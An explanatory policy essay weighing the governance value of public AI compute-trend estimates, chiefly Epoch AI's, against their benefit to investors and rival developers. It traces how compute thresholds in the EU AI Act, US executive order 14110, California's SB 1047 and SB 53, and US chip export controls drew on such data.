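# Public research on AI compute trends: its value for governance and its benefit to investors

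## The argument, the objection and the terms they use

Researchers outside the AI companies publish estimates of how much computing power goes into AI models, who owns the chips, and how fast both are growing. Governments use these estimates to decide which models a rule should cover. Investors and AI developers also read them. People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about whether publishing the estimates does more good than harm.

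Much of the disagreement concerns Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation. According to its page *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models and became an organisation after a widely read 2022 paper. It gives away its datasets on models, chips and data centres. It also sells research to clients including AI companies, governments and investment firms, as its director Jaime Sevilla wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025).

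### One estimate and three readers

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest on public record. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one such operation, such as a single addition, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments that precede it. A developer's total use of computing power can therefore rise while its training compute falls, as Epoch thinks happened at OpenAI between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

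Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's compute at 246 million H100-hours, based on known details about its predecessor, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Spread over that many chip-hours, 5 × 10^26 operations come to roughly 560 trillion per chip per second.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or rule applies to a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and several American rules have used 10^26. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one, so an official deciding whether a rule applies to the model would reach the same answer even if the estimate were four times too high. Some policy researchers already use Epoch's estimates when developers don't disclose their own figures. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will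 a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) quotes the Grok 4 estimate and asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The question is settled by the developer's own statement if there is one, and by Epoch's estimate otherwise.

An investor cares more about the cost. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch also finds that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An investor who expects this growth to continue can estimate that a run one year later would take 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and, at the same price per operation, cost close to $2.5 billion. The actual cost would be lower because chips get cheaper per operation. Even so, a rough estimate helps the investor judge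 which developers can afford the next model and how much they will buy from chipmakers and power companies. If the estimate leads them to invest more or sooner, the result is an investment spillover, which is extra or earlier spending on AI capabilities caused by research published for another purpose.

A rival developer can use the estimate to see how far behind it is. Epoch AI lists Pangu Ultra, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Grok 4 used about 45 times as much compute. Developers do make such comparisons. Inflection, an American start-up, reported that it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, and the developers of Pangu Ultra also compared their compute use with that of other models. Neither case is evidence that a developer took its figures from Epoch. Critics call trend data a race map when someone uses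 it to see who leads, by how much, and which input to buy next.

Trend research is the published measurement and extrapolation of AI inputs and capabilities, such as compute, chips, cost, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores. These measurements and projections gain uses when combined. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, combined Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 with its measurements of data centres to calculate how many such models each site could train in a month. Lee expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to train more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses.

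Figures about countries show the double use most clearly. In November 2026 Epoch reported that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An American official can use that figure as evidence on whether export controls are working, while a planner in Beijing can use it to see how large a gap there is to close. Export controls are rules that require a licence to send chips, computing access or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad.

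### The defence, step by step

Sevilla told AXRP, in its episode *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), that the data collection started out of frustration that people were discussing AI progress without being very quantitative, even though the systems already existed and anyone could have studied them systematically. The argument for publishing the results has since become one about government. It has five premises and a conclusion.

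1. Governments cannot write some policies, or keep them current, without data on compute trends.
2. Regulators did rely on public trend research for such policies.
3. The data are accurate enough for that use.
4. The data have to be public. Confidential reports to governments would not do the same work.
5. Investors would have spent much the same on AI if nobody had published the data.
6. So the benefit of publishing outweighs the cost.

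The need for data in premise 1 comes from how a threshold works. Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability and the risk that comes with it, meaning that it tends to move with them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists its advantages. A developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so a rule based on it falls mainly on developers with a lot of money. The paper calls compute an imperfect proxy, since some high-compute models may be of little concern and some low-compute models could be dangerous.

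A proxy like this goes out of date, partly because more and more models cross any fixed line. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, also weakens the link between compute and risk. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, mentioned both developments to the legal news service Out-Law in 2025, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek as an example of frontier capability from less compute, and said that the EU's threshold should change over time. The United States is still debating where to draw a line. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks,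 a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He put that line about 100 times below the compute of leading models and warned of costs to smaller developers. Both sides of that debate need to know roughly how much compute the leading models use.

Premise 2 is a historical claim, and it supports premise 1 less than it may seem to. Officials can cite a figure because it is available, even when they could have written the same rule without it. Evidence that officials relied on the data therefore has to include some sign that the data changed what they did.

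How accurate a compute estimate needs to be depends on how close the model is to the regulatory threshold. Epoch estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold, and marks the estimate as low-precision. If that figure is too high by a little more than a factor of two, GPT-4 is below the threshold, whereas the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be too high by a factor of fifty for that model to be below it.

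Premise 4, which requires the data to be public, matters more than its place in the list suggests. If governments could get the same numbers privately, they could have the benefit without giving anything to investors or rivals. A defender can answer that companies seldom volunteer such data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on a related measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan noted that labs rarely share data of this kind. The purpose of publishing it was pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. Companies that agree on a pace need a common measure, but it doesn't necessarily have to be on a public website, and a law could also require developers to report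 to a regulator in confidence. A defender therefore has to explain what journalists, legislators, outside researchers and foreign governments add by being able to see and check the numbers.

Premise 5 is a claim about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the publication. The claim is that investors would have spent about the same without it, which can be true even if they read the research and like it.

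The defence is weakest when the same test is applied to governments. If investors would have found the numbers elsewhere, regulators might have too, so the defender needs a reason for the difference. Sevilla gives one in the 2025 essay, writing that by default most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Large investors can pay for analysts or ask the companies directly, and a parliamentary committee usually can't. But Epoch AI also includes "stakeholders from other industries" among those with the poor view, and calls up-to-date data "crucial for decisions in investments, governance and elsewhere". If that is right about investments, some investors are learning something new, and premise 5 then depends on their not spending more as a result.

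### What the critics deny

A critic of publication can accept much of this argument, including that the figures are accurate and that regulators have used them. A more accurate estimate of a rival's compute gives regulators better evidence, but it also shows the rival's competitors more clearly where they stand in the race.

The critic mainly denies premise 5, arguing that a clear chart of capability rising with compute convinces undecided people that spending on compute reliably produces capable AI, and that some of them then spend more or start earlier. This matters only if some readers would not otherwise have known this. Leading developers probably would have, since they know their own training runs and can employ people to estimate everyone else's. Newcomers, investors from outside the field and governments without a large AI industry are less likely to have known without the chart.

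The worry about racing can stand even if premise 5 is true. Without any new investors, a developer that learns it has a tenth of a competitor's compute may move money from other work into chips, and a state may subsidise a data centre. The numbered defence includes only investors' spending as a cost, so a critic who points to rivals accepts the first five lines but rejects the sixth, because it leaves out this other spending.

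Some critics will also reject premise 4 and ask researchers to share the same work with fewer people. This is much milder than asking for the research to stop, and it loses little of the benefit if most of that benefit comes from governments reading the work.

An investor can act on a new estimate within days, but a legislature may take years, by which time the estimate is out of date. A defender of the research will reply that the benefit comes more from the long series of data than from any one estimate, and that the series will be available when the legislature takes up the subject.

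### The exchange of 2022

The dispute is as old as Epoch itself, which Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Announcing Epoch*, posted on the EA Forum on 27 June 2022. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has long taken an interest in AI risk. In the announcement, they mentioned with some pride that *The Economist* had featured their work on compute trends.

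Two days later a commenter called ofer asked how Epoch decided what to analyse and how to communicate it. Such analyses could be extremely beneficial, ofer wrote, but getting many people more excited about scaling up models could be counterproductive. *The Economist* had run its article under the title "The blessings of scale". The commenter explicitly made no claim about whether that article had done net harm.

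Sevilla answered the same day and described Epoch's publication policy. Any member of staff could object to a planned paper or post, which would start a discussion. Epoch would not publish if the staff concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit, and the staff would ask trusted partners if they could not agree. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately with selected readers. Sevilla also argued that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these matters openly. He thought that talk of scaling was "unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI", because they already had huge incentives, and that people working on safety would gain from seeing the best available guesses.

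This is an early form of premise 5, and it is narrower than the defence requires. Sevilla spoke only of major companies, not of smaller investors, newcomers or states. The reply also came five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer people outside the field were paying attention to scaling, so a widely read article could have changed more minds then than a year later.

Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often the policy had made a difference. On 1 July Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular products, none of which had led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three other occasions when the group dropped a project or edited information out of an article, for reasons such as not wanting to call attention to a topic. So Epoch's staff believed at the time that publication could draw harmful attention to some subjects, but they judged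 that the general trend in compute was not one of them.

Epoch later described its position differently. *What is Epoch?* calls the organisation "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and says Epoch will continue projects that speed up or slow down AI as long as their main purpose is public understanding. Sevilla's reason is that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. On that view, better-informed investors are one of the benefits of the research, but ofer saw the matter very differently.

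## How compute thresholds in law drew on trend data

Compute thresholds are the easiest place to check whether governments used trend research. Each one is a single number in a public document, and the committees and advisers who worked on it left papers that name some of their sources. Officials may have used trend data to choose the number, to justify it after someone else had chosen it, or to revise it as models grew. Evidence that they used the data to choose or revise the number best supports the case for publishing trend research, because in those cases the data could have changed the rule.

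### What a legislator has to know

A legislator who wants a rule to cover only the most advanced models has to know how much compute was used to train them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted four models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2023. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have applied only to future models, while 10^25 would have covered the few leading models of that time.

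The growth of training compute determines how long either threshold keeps that meaning. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they grow tenfold in about 18 months. But the trend is a poor guide to particular dates. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra at that rate would have suggested a model above 10^26 by mid-2024. In Epoch's data, the largest model of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used less training compute than Gemini Ultra, and no model crossed 10^26 until Grok 3 in February 2025.

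Legislators also need to know what a training run at the threshold costs and how many models and developers the threshold will cover, because someone has to read the reports those developers file. At the price per FLOP that Epoch gives for Grok 4, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $98 million and one of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. Few companies can spend $98 million on one model, but many more can raise $10 million, which is why opponents of the 10^25 threshold in the 2026 federal bill so often bring up start-ups.

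### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. Companies developing a model above it had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

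The order gives no source for either number. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, interprets the general threshold as a deliberate attempt to catch models above the existing frontier, because they may have new dangerous capabilities. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported above the threshold. An official could have found a number above the frontier in Epoch's charts, by asking OpenAI and Google, or by taking the next power of ten above anything then known, and the order's text does not indicate which.

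The order required the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until the department had written them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before xAI released Grok 3, so no released model in Epoch's data crossed the general threshold while the order was in force. The figure remained in use after that, in Californian bills and in an export rule on model weights that the Biden administration issued in its last days.

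### The European Act and its advisers

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities") and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

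An EU law's impact assessment is the usual place to look for the reasoning behind its numbers. The Commission wrote the AI Act's assessment for its original proposal of April 2021, which had no compute threshold. Negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later and reached agreement in December 2023. Recital 111 of the Act explains which computation counts towards the total but cites no dataset for the threshold.

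The fullest discussion from inside the process came afterwards, in a study that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The study has the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, as Heim and Koessler's paper, and Heim co-wrote both. Sevilla of Epoch also co-wrote the study. The JRC had advised on the Act since 2020, but according to the study's editors it began its internal technical work on the general-purpose chapter only after the December 2023 agreement. A pool of 15 outside experts then worked from September 2024 to June 2025, and the study appeared in October 2025, 22 months after the agreement.

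Even these advisers had to infer why the threshold was set at 10^25. Erben and colleagues write that it was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. This is plausible, since four models were above the threshold when negotiations ended. But the advisers had good access to the Commission and would presumably have cited a public record of the choice if one existed. The published documents do not show that trend data determined the European number.

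There is better evidence that trend data informed advice on updating the threshold. Article 51(3) of the Act provides for updates as technology develops, and the study advised on how to make them. Using Epoch's figure of four- to five-fold annual growth in training compute, it calculated that a threshold reviewed every six months has to leave room for the largest training runs to double before the next review. It recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It argued that the aim should be to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

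Whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered depends on its purpose. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. A shortage of regulatory staff is a reason to raise it, as is society's improved ability to defend itagainst what older models can do. Erben and colleagues therefore asked the Commission to decide whether it wanted early warning of new capabilities or permanent monitoring of every model at a given capability level. They also acknowledged that such advice ages quickly, writing that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

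Trend data are part of the expert advice on the next revision, but the Commission has not yet taken that advice, and the Act's threshold is still 10^25. The editors also state that the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

The Commission also had to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold, up from 10^22 in a draft. According to the JRC's editors, the expert pool, which included trend researchers, gave input on the guidelines as part of the public consultation, before the Commission settled the figure.

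A standard approximation, which Erben and colleagues recommend, puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). By this estimate, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. Many models exceed even the higher figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above it in May of that year. The Commission certainly consulted experts, but the editors do not say what the experts advised about the threshold, so it is uncertain whether their advice changed it.

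### California, and the states that followed it

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase also used in Biden's earlier order, its likely source. An early version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one of that size. Officials would have needed data on algorithmic progress to apply this second definition. By June 2024 a cost test had replaced it, and a newly trained model was covered only if the computing power for its training cost more than $100 million.

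That month, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024) that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount of compute. The committee cited a blog post on Meta's Llama 3 model by Factorial Funds, an investment firm, for this figure. It cited a Twitter post about leaked specifications for how much text GPT-4 was trained on, and conceded that the post "may not be entirely reliable".

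This is a clear case of officials using compute data to justify a number they already had, and the committee did not get the data from Epoch. The data also differed considerably from Epoch's estimates, which put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold and Gemini Ultra at half. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer at a tenth of the threshold reaches it in about 18 months, while one at half reaches it in less than six. The first model above the threshold came eight months after the hearing. Better data would have helped the committee see how soon the bill would apply to anyone. The episode supports the first premise of the defence, that governments need such data, but counts against the second, that they relied on public trend research to get it.

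The committee considered how the compute threshold might need to change. It wrote that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be capable of serious harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless in a world with models trained with 10^28. It proposed that a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, should revise the threshold by regulation from 2027. However, the Division could not have changed the cost test, and at Epoch's estimated cost per FLOP for Grok 4, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 already cost slightly less than $100 million. As chips got cheaper, the cost test would have come to determine which models the law covered, and only the legislature could have lowered it.

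The bill also set a threshold for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, but without suitable data to base it on. A company became responsible for someone else's model if it fine-tuned that model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the main threshold. The committee compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to the leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee recognised the mismatch but had no better number to offer, so it left the matter to future regulations.

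Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which is close to a request for trend research. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The group warned against relying on any single threshold, in a passage on scope that legislators later quoted. It noted that the European Act lets regulators consider other measures, such as the number of users. It also said that governments should be able to change which metrics the thresholds use as well as their values.

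Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in autumn 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had asked for a trajectory analysis, but the threshold stayed at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Assembly committee wrote in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill drew on SB 1047, the EU Act and the working group's report. Of these, only SB 1047 contained the 10^26 figure.

The committee wrote that some models would use roughly 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. It took these figures from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A hundredfold increase in three years is 4.6-fold a year, the same rate as Epoch's median projection, so the estimate may well have originated with Epoch. The committee used the projection as background on how quickly the field was moving, but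 did not mention it when discussing the bill's scope. Wiener defended the threshold on the basis of cost, saying in a statement published by the California Legislature that companies at this level were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

The working group's advice and the opposition's complaints had more effect on the rest of the definition. SB 53 requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short transparency report. Those with annual revenues above $500 million, a figure legislators raised from $100 million during negotiations, must also publish and follow a full safety framework. The revenue test reduces the need to forecast training costs, because a company's revenue is in its accounts.

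From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must report annually to the legislature on whether to change the law's definitions. The definitions should "accurately reflect technological developments, scientific literature" and accepted national and international standards, according to the law as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Earlier versions of the bill would have let the attorney general change the scope by regulation. Under the final text, the department can only recommend changes, and legislators must pass an amendment to make them.

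The department will need to estimate how many models exceed the threshold, and the most likely sources for that estimate are outside government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, relied on "outside analysts" when it wrote that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. The law's standard of "scientific literature" gives the department a formal basis for using published research. No report has appeared yet, so it is not known whether the department will do so.

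New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that California's law inspired the other two. New York's legislature first passed its law in 2025, with a threshold of 10^26 and a cost test of $100 million, and amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. All three states also let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Legislators who want their rules to fit together have a good reason to copy another state's definition, which they can do without trend data.

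California may soon attach heavier duties to its definition. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Newsom proposed emergency powers to shut AI systems down, minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. These proposals are not yet law. A rough threshold is good enough for deciding who must publish a report, but legislators will have to defend its position much more carefully if it also decides whose system the state may shut down.

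### How many models a fixed line will catch

In 2025, after legislators had chosen thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, researchers published the main forecasts of how many models would exceed them. The forecasts came too late to inform the original choice, but they can help with updating the thresholds.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total amount of computing that AI will use. In Epoch's data, the compute going into new models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. In a separate forecast, all AI computing grew 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the slower rate three times the weight of the faster one, a choice they called subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of this computing would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

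The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would hold, and let the largest run take between 5% and 50% of each year's total. If its share is small, several developers can carry out runs of about that size, and more models cross any given threshold. The simulation adds models in each size range until they have used up the compute for that range. After 1,000 repetitions, they obtained the medians below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

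| Models | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

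The number of new models above each fixed compute threshold rises every year. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the median forecast is 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. They call this considerable evidence, which seems too strong. They had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years they tested. Some of the intervals were also so wide that the true count was likely to fall inside them. For models above 10^23 by the end of 2023, the forecast ran from 36 to 128, and the true count was 54.

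Epoch's researchers projected spending on the computing cluster for the largest training run, then used the price of computing and the length of the run to estimate its size. They estimated the sizes of each year's other models relative to the largest, using the proportions seen since 2010. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. This gives about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, the figure Epoch has publicised, and 235 by 2030. The counts are about 10 and 61 in the low scenario, where investment stalls at $30 billion, and about 80 and 528 in the high scenario, where it reaches $1 trillion. The researchers first assumed more investment in the median and high scenarios, but lowered it when they saw how much electricity all the training runs together would need.

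The two median forecasts for the turn of 2027, 24 and about 30, are close, but both teams used the same Epoch dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch's data, and their forecast for models above 10^25 has intervals that run from 25 to 2,007 over three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119. An office that has to hire evaluators can plan with the narrower range, but the wider one is almost useless for that purpose. The difference comes mostly from the modelling.

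The number of models that a regulator will have to deal with will differ from all of these counts. Epoch's dataset includes only notable models, for example those with many users, high training costs or record benchmark scores, so it misses some, mostly smaller ones. Epoch also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because the company made R1 by training V3 further, whereas a regulator might count two. The counts can also be too high. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU has no authority over a model that its developer offers only in China. Despite these differences, the growth in compute alone means that a fixed compute threshold catches more models every year, which a legislator could have concluded from a single chart in 2023.

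### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A government can avoid the rising count by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter, and for the next three months the rules apply to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would fall below that but above the EU's present threshold. The last row of the table shows that this rule would cover about 15 new models a year, with no upward trend, because the threshold rises as models use more compute.

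The two kinds of threshold treat a smaller developer very differently. Suppose that a company uses a hundredth of the leader's compute and that both increase their runs 4.5-fold a year. The time until the smaller company reaches the leader's present level is the number of years in which 4.5-fold growth multiplies compute by 100:

t = ln(100) / ln(4.5) ≈ 3.1 years

If the leader's model is Grok 4, the smaller company starts with a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It crosses the European threshold of 10^25 in less than six months and the Californian threshold of 10^26 in about two years. After three years it trains a model as large as Grok 4, but the leader's runs are still 100 times larger. A relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run never applies to this company, however large its models become.

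Whether that is a good result depends on where the danger comes from. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, a Grok 4-sized model is no safer when it is three years behind the leader, unless people have learned to defend against it in the meantime. If the main worry is unprecedented capabilities, those will probably appear first in the largest training runs, and a regulator with limited staff should look there. Kumar and Manning leave the question open. Heim and Koessler think the EU has in effect answered it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which change over time. On their reading, the Commission has to adjust the 10^25 figure as the frontier advances.

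Erben and colleagues considered tying the threshold to the largest training run, or to the general growth trend so that one unusual model would matter less. They objected that developers would find it hard to plan, because a competitor's announcement could change the rules that apply to them, and that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose the size of a run. The formula would also not account for algorithmic progress. They preferred a permanent expert body that would watch the field and adjust the threshold by judgement.

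A relative threshold would depend on trend data more than any other design, because the regulator could not state the rule without an estimate of the largest training run. Neither the EU nor California has adopted one. Under their laws, a developer needs to know only its own compute, which doesn't require a public dataset.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only for a limited role. Because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the government and examine the model more closely. The results of that examination should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, can start at the compute threshold, provided that the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

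Other fields already use simple thresholds to decide which cases need closer scrutiny. American environmental regulators first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Officials can count users easily, although the risk from a platform does not suddenly jump at that number.

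Heim and Koessler agree that there are better measures of risk than compute, such as tests of what a model can do. But a developer can run such tests only once it has a model, which is too late for a first filter. They therefore want governments to use compute first and capability tests afterwards. Improvements that a developer makes after the main training run, called post-training enhancements, can match the effect of using 5 to 20 times the original compute. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold by what the finished product can do, and perhaps lowering it by a factor of ten as a safety margin.

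The European Act comes close to this design. A developer whose model is above 10^25 can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as risky on other grounds. California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves out every model below 10^26, even though Newsom had complained when he vetoed SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones that bill covered. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fall below the threshold, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they are far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

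If the threshold is only a filter, its exact position matters less, and so does precise data for choosing it. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and a round of tests. Missing a dangerous model just below the line is a worse mistake, and developers may have a reason to stop there. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports the worry that companies will keep their runs slightly under 10^26 to avoid the law. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts training compute generally ends up with a less capable model, so avoiding the rule also removes some of the need for it. That argument is good for a company that would otherwise have trained a model five times larger, but much weaker for one that was going to finish at 1.1 × 10^26 and can make up the difference with better post-training.

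## How export controls drew on data about chips and training runs

Under a domestic compute threshold, developers only have to count their own operations. Export officials have a harder task, because they want to limit what people abroad can do with American chips and models, and many of those people will tell them nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes the controls, can find a chip's speed on its data sheet. But it may also need estimates of how many such chips companies have sold or smuggled into a country, what share of the world's computing power that country has, and how much compute a developer needs for a given capability.

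### Controls based on a chip's specifications

The first controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the aim was to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A year later, in 2023, BIS changed the technical criteria and extended the controls to more countries.

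The criteria use a score called total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest rules apply to any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also apply from 1,600 upwards if the chip has high performance for its area, since a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by combining many small chips. Lighter rules cover most chips from 2,400 upwards. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just below that threshold.

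Officials and Nvidia can apply such a rule using a chip's data sheet and simple arithmetic, without knowing how fast training compute is growing. But officials chose what to measure based on how developers used chips at the time, and that has changed. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that the controls date from a time when inference, the running of a trained model, was a small part of frontier development. Developers now use inference to generate training data, carry out reinforcement learning and let a model reason for longer before it answers. The H20 is good at inference, so its low TPP understates its value to a Chinese developer.

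Trend research can help here by showing that a measure has gone out of date. Some evidence suggests that policy analysts use it this way. In a survey reply printed in Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security wrote that Epoch's work on reasoning models had helped him describe key trends in his policy reports. Epoch chose which replies to print, so the survey is better evidence that such readers exist than of how many there are.

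### The Framework and its control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as the most comprehensive American attempt yet to regulate the world's access to computing power. Earlier controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from a few countries, but the Framework dealt with large numbers of chips going to any country, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to decide at what quantity to restrict them.

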